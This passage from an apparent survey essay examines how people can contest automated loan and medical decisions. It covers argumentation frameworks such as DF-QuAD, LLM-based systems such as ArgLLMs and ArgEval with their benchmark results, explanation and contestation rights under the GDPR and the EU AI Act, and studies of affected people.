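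### When the bank's reasons are not the model's

The representative defends a refusal with reasons from the policy, even if the model relied on the applicant's postcode. If the policy supports a refusal because of her short credit history, her appeal fails, and the dialogue never reveals why the model refused her.

Some legal scholarship accepts leaving a model's inner workings closed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, would focus instead on how the model fits into the lender's whole decision procedure. It says that formulas and numerical weights are useless to a borrower. It also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

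A justification may be enough for one applicant. If the policy is sound and clearly requires a refusal, she was not entitled to the loan, however the model used her postcode. But suppose the model approves people in rich districts who have short histories and no guarantor, and refuses people like them in poor districts. The bank can defend each refusal with the same rule, and nobody contests the approvals, even though they are the decisions that break the policy.

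An applicant could expose the problem with an argument from similarity, but applicants in poor districts rarely know whom the bank has approved elsewhere. An auditor could test for the problem with the method from *Interrogating the Black Box*, by running the model on applications that differ only in the postcode. Regular audits are therefore needed alongside the dialogue.

The black-box assumption also limits what an applicant can say about the algorithm. According to Leofante and colleagues, she would need a global explanation to challenge the model as a whole, and LIME's feature weights do not provide one. Dignum and colleagues list the algorithm among the possible targets of a challenge, but without a global explanation she can challenge only the pattern of its decisions.

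### Who decides which arguments count

Automatic arbitration would require the institution to set a strict list of admissible arguments and evidence. A bank could leave out arguments about fairness, or accept guarantors' promises only if they were made at one of its branches. Dignum and colleagues reply that people could contest and audit the list itself, but they don't specify who would hear such a challenge. If the bank heard the challenge and applied the same list, a complaint that the list was too short might be inadmissible.

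Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, questions whether a company can provide an adequate process and fair results when its interests do not always align with those of its users, according to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine.

The compliance contract is a partial answer, since users and regulators can help negotiate it before anyone contests a decision. But Aler Tubella and colleagues ask for outside participation only where possible. A bank that found outside participation inconvenient could write the contract alone and then use it to dismiss complaints. To prevent this, the law would have to require a regulator to approve the contract.

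Freiesleben and colleagues see an advantage in holding decision makers to their own principles. Most disputes about algorithmic decisions will never reach a court, so the applicant and the bank will have to negotiate. An applicant who can show that the bank broke a rule it chose for itself is in a stronger position than one who appeals to a principle the bank never accepted. This helps in the case of the lost guarantor, but it does little for someone who objects to a rule the bank likes, unless that rule conflicts with another of the bank's commitments.

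A further problem is that the arbitrator has access to the strengths of the arguments but the parties may not. An applicant who can't see the ranking can neither tell which of her arguments might win nor dispute the ranking. The bank could easily solve this by publishing the priorities with the rest of the policy.

### Objections that do not fit the language

The applicant's last objection in the prototype is that gender should not determine caregiving obligations. Prudens stores this claim about how the bank ought to decide as a perception, `perceive implies -female_obligations`, with a strength of 26. The opposing rule, which infers such obligations from the applicant's gender, has a strength of 18.

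The encoding gives the right result in the script, but it treats a moral or legal principle as an observed fact about one woman. Any objection of principle entered this way would automatically defeat the rule it challenged, even a good rule. The discriminatory rule also stays in the policy, so the next woman would have to object too. A better encoding would represent the objection as an argument about the rule's priority, as Gorgias allows, and base it on a norm such as the law against sex discrimination. The bank could then reply, and a successful objection could lead to the rule's removal.

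Arguments from values are even harder to represent. An arbitrator can assess the claim that a refusal is unfair only if its language has a term for fairness and rules for when it applies. Somebody has to write those rules in advance, even though the parties may disagree about what counts as fair. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that complex norms are hard to capture, especially those that require extensive knowledge of the world or reasoning about causes and consequences.

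Translating an objection into a formal argument can also change its meaning. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the guarantees of formal argumentation depend on how accurately and completely a system has extracted the arguments. For example, an applicant might say that she has paid her debts abroad for twenty years, and the language model might match this to the closest available argument, that she has long had an account with the bank. The arbitrator would correctly reject that argument because she has no such account, but it would not have considered her record of paying debts abroad.

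One remedy is to let people add to the formal scenario in their own words. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a web-based tool that builds on ABDA, a program in which users play a formal discussion game by choosing moves written in logical notation. ABDA-NL lets them inspect and extend a scenario in ordinary language, while the formal reasoner still determines which conclusions hold. The demonstration uses *Popov v. Hayashi*, a well-known American lawsuit over a valuable baseball. Our applicant could use such a tool to add her foreign payment record as a new argument. She would still need to check that the tool had translated it correctly, and someone would have to decide how strong the argument was.

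Any fixed policy language will be unable to express some objections, so the arbitrator needs a way to report that it cannot assess them. *Record Sufficiency* describes TRACE, a format for recording how someone evaluated an argument, whose possible verdicts are accept, qualify, reject and defer. An arbitrator that could defer would pass an applicant's objection to a loan officer when no rule matched it, instead of rejecting it. The officer would need the authority to change the policy, or the next applicant with the same objection would have to wait for an officer too.

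## Building contestable arguments with large language models

An arbitrator with a fixed list of arguments cannot assess an objection that nobody anticipated. A large language model can write arguments about almost any decision, but if it also made the decision, an applicant could not tell whether those arguments affected the outcome. Several research groups therefore use the language model only to write and score arguments for and against a decision, and a fixed formula computes the decision from the scores.

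### Arguments with scores

These systems use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which is "bipolar" because arguments can support one another as well as attack. A QBAF is a quadruple ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is a finite set of arguments, R⁻ contains the attacks, and R⁺ contains the supports. No pair of arguments may be in both R⁻ and R⁺. τ gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own.

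A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Most of the systems use DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which dates from 2016. It first combines the strengths of the attackers into one number:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If there are no attackers, F is 0. DF-QuAD combines the supporters in the same way. Let v₀ be the argument's base score, vₐ the combined attack and vₛ the combined support. The final strength is:

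- v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ) if the attack is at least as strong as the support
- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ) if the support is stronger

For the applicant whose guarantor the bank failed to record, the claim that the bank should grant her loan has a base score of 0.5. Her income supports the claim with strength 0.7. Her short credit history attacks it with strength 0.6, and her apparent lack of a guarantor attacks it with strength 0.5. The combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.45. The bank grants a loan only if the final strength is above 0.5, so it refuses hers.

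The applicant then produces the guarantor's signed promise, which attacks the argument about the missing guarantor and reduces the strength of this second attacker to 0. The combined attack falls to 0.6, the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.55, and she gets the loan. Her evidence did not have to be conclusive, because a promise with any strength above 0.5 would have reversed the refusal.

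In a list of prioritised rules, one strong rule defeats any number of weaker ones, but under DF-QuAD, which scores arguments, weak ones add up. Four objections with a strength of 0.3 combine to 0.76, which outweighs the applicant's income. If a language model wrote the same weak objection four times in different words, the bank could refuse her for a single poor reason.

### ArgLLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use QBAFs to judge whether claims are true. Their systems, called ArgLLMs, work in three steps:

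1. A prompt asks a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. A second prompt asks how confident the model is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, which counts as true if the result is above 0.5.

At depth 1, the graph consists of the claim, one argument supporting it and one attacking it. At depth 2, each of those two arguments also gets a supporter and an attacker, which makes seven arguments in total, including the claim. The claim's initial score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

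The researchers tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared ArgLLMs with direct prompting and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models, using the better of the two depths for each kind of ArgLLM.

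| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74% | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 85% | 76% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. This holds for the last column, but the calculation there includes the model's own rating of the claim, which no argument supports. If that rating is 0.9, the combined attack has to exceed the combined support by more than 0.44 to make the verdict false. When the claim starts with a neutral rating instead, only the arguments affect the verdict, and accuracy is three to eight percentage points lower. An applicant could therefore receive a graph of arguments for a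 decision that depends largely on one unexplained number.

### What a challenge can change

A user can contest an ArgLLM's verdict by changing a score or adding an argument. In one example, an ArgLLM rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive version in which users can add a supporter or an attacker to any argument in the graph.

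Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never have the opposite effect to the one intended. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The guarantor's promise is a pro argument because it attacks an attacker. DF-QuAD has two properties:

- *Base score contestability*: raising the base score of a pro argument never makes the claim weaker, and raising that of a con argument never makes it stronger.
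- *Argument relation contestability*: the same holds for adding a new pro or con argument.

A user who tells a chatbot that it is wrong has no such guarantee. However, both properties restrict only the direction of a change, so a good argument may have no effect. As long as one objection to the loan has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1, and answering the other objections makes no difference. Quadratic energy, another gradual semantics, satisfies stricter versions of both properties, in which the claim's strength always changes.

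The second property also assumes that the existing scores stay the same. If the language model rescored the whole graph after the applicant added her argument, the case for refusal could become stronger. Somebody also has to score the new argument. If the model gave the guarantor's promise only 0.3, the strength of her claim would rise from 0.45 to 0.48, and the bank would still refuse.

### Several models or retrieved documents

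*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has several small models write arguments about the same claim, merges the resulting graphs into one, and uses GPT-4o mini to score the arguments. It can also merge arguments with similar meanings, which would help with repeated objections but lowered accuracy by almost one percentage point on average. In its best configurations, MArgE was more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone on TruthfulClaim (84% against 80%), slightly more accurate on StrategyClaim (80% against 79%) and less accurate on MedClaim (73% against 76%).

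MArgE's results, like those of ArgLLMs, depend heavily on having a model rate the claim directly. Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments added about 13 percentage points on average. Without that rating, MArgE scored only 58% on MedClaim, where guessing would give 50%.

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents a fact-checking method in which the arguments are passages retrieved from documents. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then looks for support and conflict between the passages. Every base score is 0.5. On a set of public health claims, ArgRAG with GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages per claim was 90% accurate. The same model was 84% accurate without documents and 67% accurate when it read the passages and answered directly.

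Users can compare a passage with its source and contest its label or score. In one example, a user lowers one study's score to 0.1 and raises another's to 0.9, based on their quality. The claim's strength falls to 0.46, so the system no longer accepts it. However, a discredited study starts with the same score as a sound one and keeps it until a user objects.

ArgRAG uses quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths on each side. If E is the total support minus the total attack, the claim's strength moves towards 1 when E is positive and towards 0 when E is negative, by a fraction E² / (1 + E²) of the remaining distance. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of semantics made little difference to overall accuracy, but it can change the outcome of a single case. Suppose one argument with a strength of 0.7 supports a loan and two with a strength of 0.4 each attack it. DF-QuAD gives the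 loan a strength of 0.53 and quadratic energy gives it 0.495, so the applicant would get the loan only under DF-QuAD.

### Tests with a newer model

These experiments used models that are now long out of date. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on six collections of debates and legal cases. The task was to predict outcomes, such as which side won a debate or whether a reply changed someone's mind. DeepSeek alone was right in 74.4% of cases, while ArgLLMs built on it were right in 65.7% at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2. ArgRAG also did worse than ordinary use of retrieved documents on some fact-checking datasets.

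Debates are difficult for ArgLLMs, which generate their own arguments even though the transcript already contains the relevant ones. Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, generates arguments from each speaker's perspective and was 78.4% accurate. But it takes the claim's base score from a separate decision model that was 77.0% accurate by itself, so the arguments added only 1.4 percentage points.

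Their method for retrieved evidence, Qlt-Arg, uses credibility scores to decide which of two conflicting passages attacks the other. It then computes the grounded set and gives a language model all the passages, with the accepted ones marked. This improved accuracy, but the language model makes the final decision and may ignore the marks, so an applicant who defeated the bank's argument in such a graph could still be refused.

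### General arguments from written guidelines

ArgLLMs and ArgRAG build a new graph for each case, so a correction helps only one applicant. Dejl, Williams and Toni designed ArgEval to make contestation global. It writes its arguments once, from documents such as a lending manual or a clinical guideline, and reuses them in every case. A language model prepares the arguments as follows:

1. It reads the documents in sections and lists the possible decisions, grouping specific options under general ones and noting which passages mention each.
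2. For each option, it writes arguments for and against, and states in plain words when each argument applies.
3. It gives each argument a base score. The option itself gets either 0.5 or an estimated score.
4. It turns the conditions into formal tests that a program can check, and lists all the facts that these tests require.

For each new case, the language model only has to find the listed facts in the description. A program then removes every argument whose condition is not met, along with any arguments attached to it. For example, one argument against brain surgery applies if the tumour involves areas with essential functions, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of general fitness. DF-QuAD then computes a score for each option.

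The result resembles a policy but has scores instead of priorities. A bank could use the same method to compare several options, such as the full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal. People can contest the arguments, their scores, the list of options, the facts extracted from a case, or the definitions of those facts.

### The brain tumour test

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The language model gpt-oss-20b identified 179 treatment entries in four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept the nine most common single treatments. They wrote 360 short patient descriptions with the help of a language model, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a tumour marker test, five fitness levels, three tumour locations and two sexes. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment for each patient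 as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, giving 3,240 labels.

They compared ArgEval with two alternatives. In direct scoring, a language model reads the relevant guideline passages and the patient's description, then rates each treatment from 0 to 1. The other, an adapted ArgLLM, builds a new graph for every patient and treatment. For each method, the table shows the variant with the best label match, which is the share of scores that fit their labels. The ranking score measures how well a method puts the better treatments first, and a perfect score is 1. Tokens are the units of text that a language model produces.

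| Language model | Method | Label match | Ranking score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Direct scoring | 87.8% | 0.958 | 6.6 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adapted ArgLLM | 86.8% | 0.963 | 19.9 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval | 84.9% | 0.942 | 1.9 million |
| Qwen3-30B | Direct scoring | 86.3% | 0.953 | 5.4 million |
| Qwen3-30B | Adapted ArgLLM | 86.2% | 0.974 | 21.7 million |
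| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval | 88.2% | 0.977 | 1.4 million |

With its best settings, ArgEval was about as accurate as the alternatives and much cheaper. But its accuracy ranged from 44% to 85% with gpt-oss-20b and from 63% to 88% with Qwen3-30B, depending on the settings. One setting gives the language model a template of questions that an oncologist helped write, such as whether a better alternative exists. At depth 2 with a neutral start, the template raised Qwen3-30B's label match from 79% to 88% but lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 85% to 70%. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled cases to choose the settings. This sensitivity is a drawback of reusing arguments, since one bad argument affects every later patient it applies to.

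The label match is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label. The ranking score is a useful check because such a system could not rank good treatments above bad ones.

### One challenge that improved later cases

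To test global contestability, Dejl and colleagues chose a variant of ArgEval with a moderate label match of 80.1% and corrected its output for one patient. The system rightly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy but ranked surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug.

The graph for the longer course contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better with the shorter one, but the arguments in favour outweighed it. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the two attacking arguments and lowered those of the four supporting ones. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the language model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the definitions of two facts on the system's list.

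After these changes, the label match over the whole dataset rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more matching labels, and the ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. Both results were better than any other method's using gpt-oss-20b.

This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other cases, but the dataset made a large gain likely. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus and half were 75 or 85 years old, so the same two mistakes could recur many times. Real patients vary more, so each correction would probably help fewer of them. The researchers also had the correct labels, which somebody contesting a real decision would not have.

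One correction is easier to justify than the other. Anyone with medical knowledge can check whether a tumour in the thalamus rules out surgery. The new scores cannot be checked this way, because the researchers adjusted them until the longer course fell just below 0.5. A loan applicant could argue that her rent record should outweigh her short credit history, but she could hardly show that the history deserves 0.55 instead of 0.6. De Angelis and colleagues' learned policies avoid this problem because they record a successful challenge as an exception to a rule.

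### Faithful to the formula

These explanations are faithful to the formula, since anyone can repeat the calculation from the arguments and scores and get the same decision. However, they do not show how the language model produced those scores.

Suppose the model reads the applicant's whole file, and her postcode leads it to score her short credit history at 0.6 instead of 0.3. With 0.3, the strength of her claim would have been 0.525 and she would have got the loan. The explanation would mention her credit history but not her postcode.

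ArgEval is less prone to this problem because the language model scores the arguments before it processes any applicant's file. The model can still extract facts incorrectly from a file, but the applicant can check them.

How a system scores arguments makes a large difference to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared four scoring methods. In one setting, accuracy ranged from 46% to 66% depending on the method. Asking the model directly for a number worked best overall and was never significantly worse than the best alternative. However, the models were small, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

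Scores also depend on wording. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B score paraphrases of the same argument. The scores had a variance of 0.013, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. In the loan example, a rewording that raised the income argument's score from 0.7 to 0.81 would turn the refusal into an approval.

The same researchers trained a scoring model by running its scores through DF-QuAD and adjusting the model whenever the verdict was wrong. On a mix of true, false and uncertain claims, the best trained scorer reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for untrained scores and 63.5% for asking Qwen3-8B directly. But its agreement with the expected ranking of arguments by quality fell from 0.88 before training to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Further training on rankings and paraphrases raised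 the agreement to 0.92 but lowered accuracy to 58.4%. A score can therefore help produce the right verdict without accurately measuring the argument's strength, although a user who wants to contest the score will read it as a measure of strength.

Their system also treats any strength between one-third and two-thirds as uncertain. The loan applicant's case would be uncertain before and after she produced the guarantor's promise, and the bank could pass her case to a loan officer. This seems sensible when a small change in wording can reverse the result.

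### Checking the arguments

A correct verdict can rest on poor arguments. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave three language models 84 false claims, each of which misrepresented a scientific study. GPT-5 reached the right verdict in about 75% of its attempts, but its reasoning matched that of human experts for only 32% of the claims. Reasoning that differs from an expert's can still be sound, and after further checks the researchers accepted 82% of GPT-5's separate lines of reasoning. The models gave their reasoning in ordinary text rather than as QBAFs, but a QBAF's verdict can also be right for poor reasons.

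Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, criticise systems like ArgLLMs because nothing checks the base scores or whether an argument supports or attacks its target. Using a second language model as a reviewer is only a partial solution. In their tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash found nearly all the structural defects they had planted in argument graphs, such as missing fields and circular support. But it wrongly flagged 11 of 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed for about 6% of the correct graphs when it was run again on the same graph. An ordinary program found every planted defect in about a millisecond, without false alarms.

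They recommend using exact checks wherever possible and leaving only the remaining questions to language models, and then to people. In ArgEval, a program could check that every condition has a valid form and refers to a fact on the list. It could not determine whether an argument is true or deserves its score. For a loan, the bank's staff and the applicant would have to judge that. The ArgLLMs, MArgE and ArgEval papers all leave user studies to future work, so their experiments do not show whether an applicant could find the faulty argument in a graph.

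## What affected people need in order to contest, and what the law gives them

An applicant can look for a faulty argument only if the bank shows her its arguments. In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act determine how much the bank must show. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers the use of personal data, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems.

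### The right to contest under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

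The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank could have an employee sign whatever the system proposes. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

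Under Article 15, people can obtain a copy of their data and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

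The CJEU ruled that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

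The agency must explain what it "actually applied." A policy that makes the decision itself can meet this requirement, but rules from a separate policy do not, even though they may justify a black box's refusal. The bank should not send the applicant all 300 rules, which would be as unhelpful as the formula. The few rules that mattered in her case would come much closer to what the court described.

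The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation fits badly with the court's own reasoning. It might not help the applicant with the lost guarantor find the bank's mistake. She would then have to use her separate right to a copy of her data, which would reveal the mistake only if the copy showed that the bank had no guarantor on record.

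### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect someone in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. It can apply even if the decision isn't fully automated, such as when a loan officer has the final say. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't include a right to contest the decision.

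Sources disagree about when Article 86 takes effect. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, give 2 August 2027. But under Article 113 of the Act, provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless it lists another date, and it lists none for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, but it did not amend or postpone Article 86. The guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

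Article 86 has therefore applied since August, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption would let a bank introduce a system in 2027, leave its design unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Organisations responsible for systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

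For now, an applicant can rely more on the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed changes to that law too, but they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

### What a policy can provide and what takes a person

A readable policy would help a bank meet some of these demands, but others require a human reviewer or an outside institution.

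| Legal demand | What a policy can provide | What takes a person or an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the logic applied | The deciding rule, the defeated rules and the missing premises | Putting them into words the applicant understands |
| Give access to personal data | The facts used in her case | Finding out whether any are false or missing |
| Allow human intervention | A summary of the dispute | A reviewer with the authority to change the decision |
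| Let her express her view | A test of whether her argument would change the result | Considering objections that the policy language can't express |
| Let her contest the decision | A new decision from corrected facts | Judging her evidence and the strength of new arguments |
| Protect trade secrets | An explanation that reveals only part of the policy | An authority or court that decides what the bank must disclose |

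An automated arbitrator therefore can't satisfy Article 22 by itself, however good its reasoning.

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that computational argumentation is the best basis for meeting the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act because, like law, it deals with rules that have exceptions and can be disputed. For example, one can represent a precedent as a rule for the plaintiff, a rule for the defendant and a priority between them. This similarity is a good reason to expect lawyers to find such explanations natural. However, neither law requires explanations in this form, and Prajescu and Confalonieri leave tests in real courts to future research.

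### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An explanation may show an applicant where to look for errors, but she also needs evidence that the decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable if it is wrong by the decision maker's own standards, and they describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing it.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can lead to different decisions. Suppose the bank trains 20 models that are equally accurate overall, and 14 of them would refuse the applicant while 6 would approve her loan. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70% are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general:

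P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues think banks should report this figure to applicants. It can never exceed 50%, so it is better suited to triggering a review than to proving that a decision is wrong. It can also mislead, because it is 10% both when 18 of the 20 models would refuse the loan and when 18 would approve it but the bank uses one of the other two. The applicant has a much stronger case in the second situation, and the bank could show this by reporting how many models would approve the loan.

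Learned policies have the same weakness, since several different policies may fit the same past applicants equally well.

*Incorrect feature values* are errors in the data about a person, such as the missing guarantor. If the applicant proves the correct values and the same model would then approve her loan, the bank has to reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To help people find such errors, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let applicants try a limited number of alternative inputs. If the policy is short, an applicant could test these alternatives on paper.

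*Overruling evidence* concerns something the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. A loan applicant might produce records of ten years of rent payments. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions are as good as the available data allow, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes that the decision maker has the extra evidence for everyone, but real applicants will mostly submit evidence that helps them. The bank has no model of how rent payments affect repayment, so the applicant has to persuade someone that the rent payments matter.

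If she succeeds, a bank with a readable policy can add a rule about rent payments without retraining anything.

Common explanation methods rarely produce evidence this strong. One of them, Anchors, looks for a small set of conditions that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar people. It might show that the model refuses almost everyone who resembles the applicant and has a short history. If she knows that a guarantor should be enough for approval, and enough of those people have one, the model must be wrong about some of them, but not necessarily about her.

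### Errors that the model's logic does not reveal

Huang and Grote start from how decisions go wrong. In their mortgage example, the error is in the bank's record, not in the model's logic, so even a perfect explanation of that logic would not reveal that the record is false.

In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so linking them to fatigue is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that his diet made the difference. To use this, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected and how his illness affects that connection. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is overruling evidence if the model didn't take it into account.

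Discrimination is harder to fit into their scheme, because they deliberately leave ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. To contest the rejections, Behm would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same result might have no such evidence.

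Checking for discrimination with counterfactuals can take many attempts. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With n characteristics that should not matter, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try changing, or 31 for five characteristics. If the policy is readable, people can search its rules for those characteristics. That search would not catch a postcode that stands in for race, so someone would still have to test the policy on different groups.

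Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times and choose their own counterfactuals, so that the bank can't select only harmless ones. The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They also propose case workers to help people decide what to ask.

Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want enough to reverse the decision. A bank could use the first standard to open a review and the second to decide it. If a loan applicant said she had named a guarantor on the form, the bank would check, and the guarantor's signed promise would be enough to change the result. If the bank required enough evidence for a reversal from the start, people who needed its records to prove their case could never get a review.

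### What studies with people have found

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions, not people affected by decisions. In about 90 minutes, each expert sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, discussed a real system and commented on a map of the research literature. The system, which belongs to the French welfare agency CAF, estimates which of 13 million households are likely to have committed fraud, and the agency flags about 100,000 a year for investigation.

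The experts had a much clearer idea of how to explain decisions than of how to contest them. They knew about appeals and courts, but many were unfamiliar with ways to build contestation into a system. One expert, asked to advise a fictional woman whom the system had flagged, said that "she doesn't stand a chance", because the system's indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them. Several thought that individual challenges would achieve little until someone dealt with the values and policy decisions behind the system.

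Schmude and colleagues also summarise earlier research on perceived fairness. In one study, explanations made people feel better informed, and ways to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations alone, however, did not lead participants to question the decision process as a whole. In another study, counterfactual explanations led people to challenge the system because the explanations revealed inconsistencies in it. The content of an explanation may therefore matter more than whether people get one. Perceived fairness is a weak test of contestability, since people might feel fairly treated by an appeals procedure that never corrects anything.

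*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) describes a 2019 project in which Lee and colleagues worked with a local community to design a system for distributing food donations. The people affected chose how much weight to give values such as income, access to food and travel time. They became more willing to accept decisions, even when a donation went elsewhere. This supports Kolářová and Schmude's view that affected people want to know a system's aims and values as well as how it works. They suggest presenting arguments for and against a system, for example on whether its mistakes could harm people. Greater acceptance can be a risk, though, because a persuasive statement of a bank's values could discourage an applicant from checking her record.

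Very little research examines how ordinary people use argumentative explanations. *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?* (Kampik, Rago and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), cites only a few relevant studies. One concerns explanations for recommendations and another explanations in formal argumentation. In a third, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic found that people's judgements followed the principles behind scored arguments more closely when they could see the arguments as a graph. These studies don't show whether a refused loan applicant could use an argumentative explanation to get the loan.

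Researchers could test this by giving people refusals that contain a hidden mistake, such as a missing guarantor, each accompanied by either a list of feature weights, a counterfactual or an explanation from a policy. They could measure how many people find the mistake. They should also include correct refusals, to see whether any of the explanations encourage groundless challenges.

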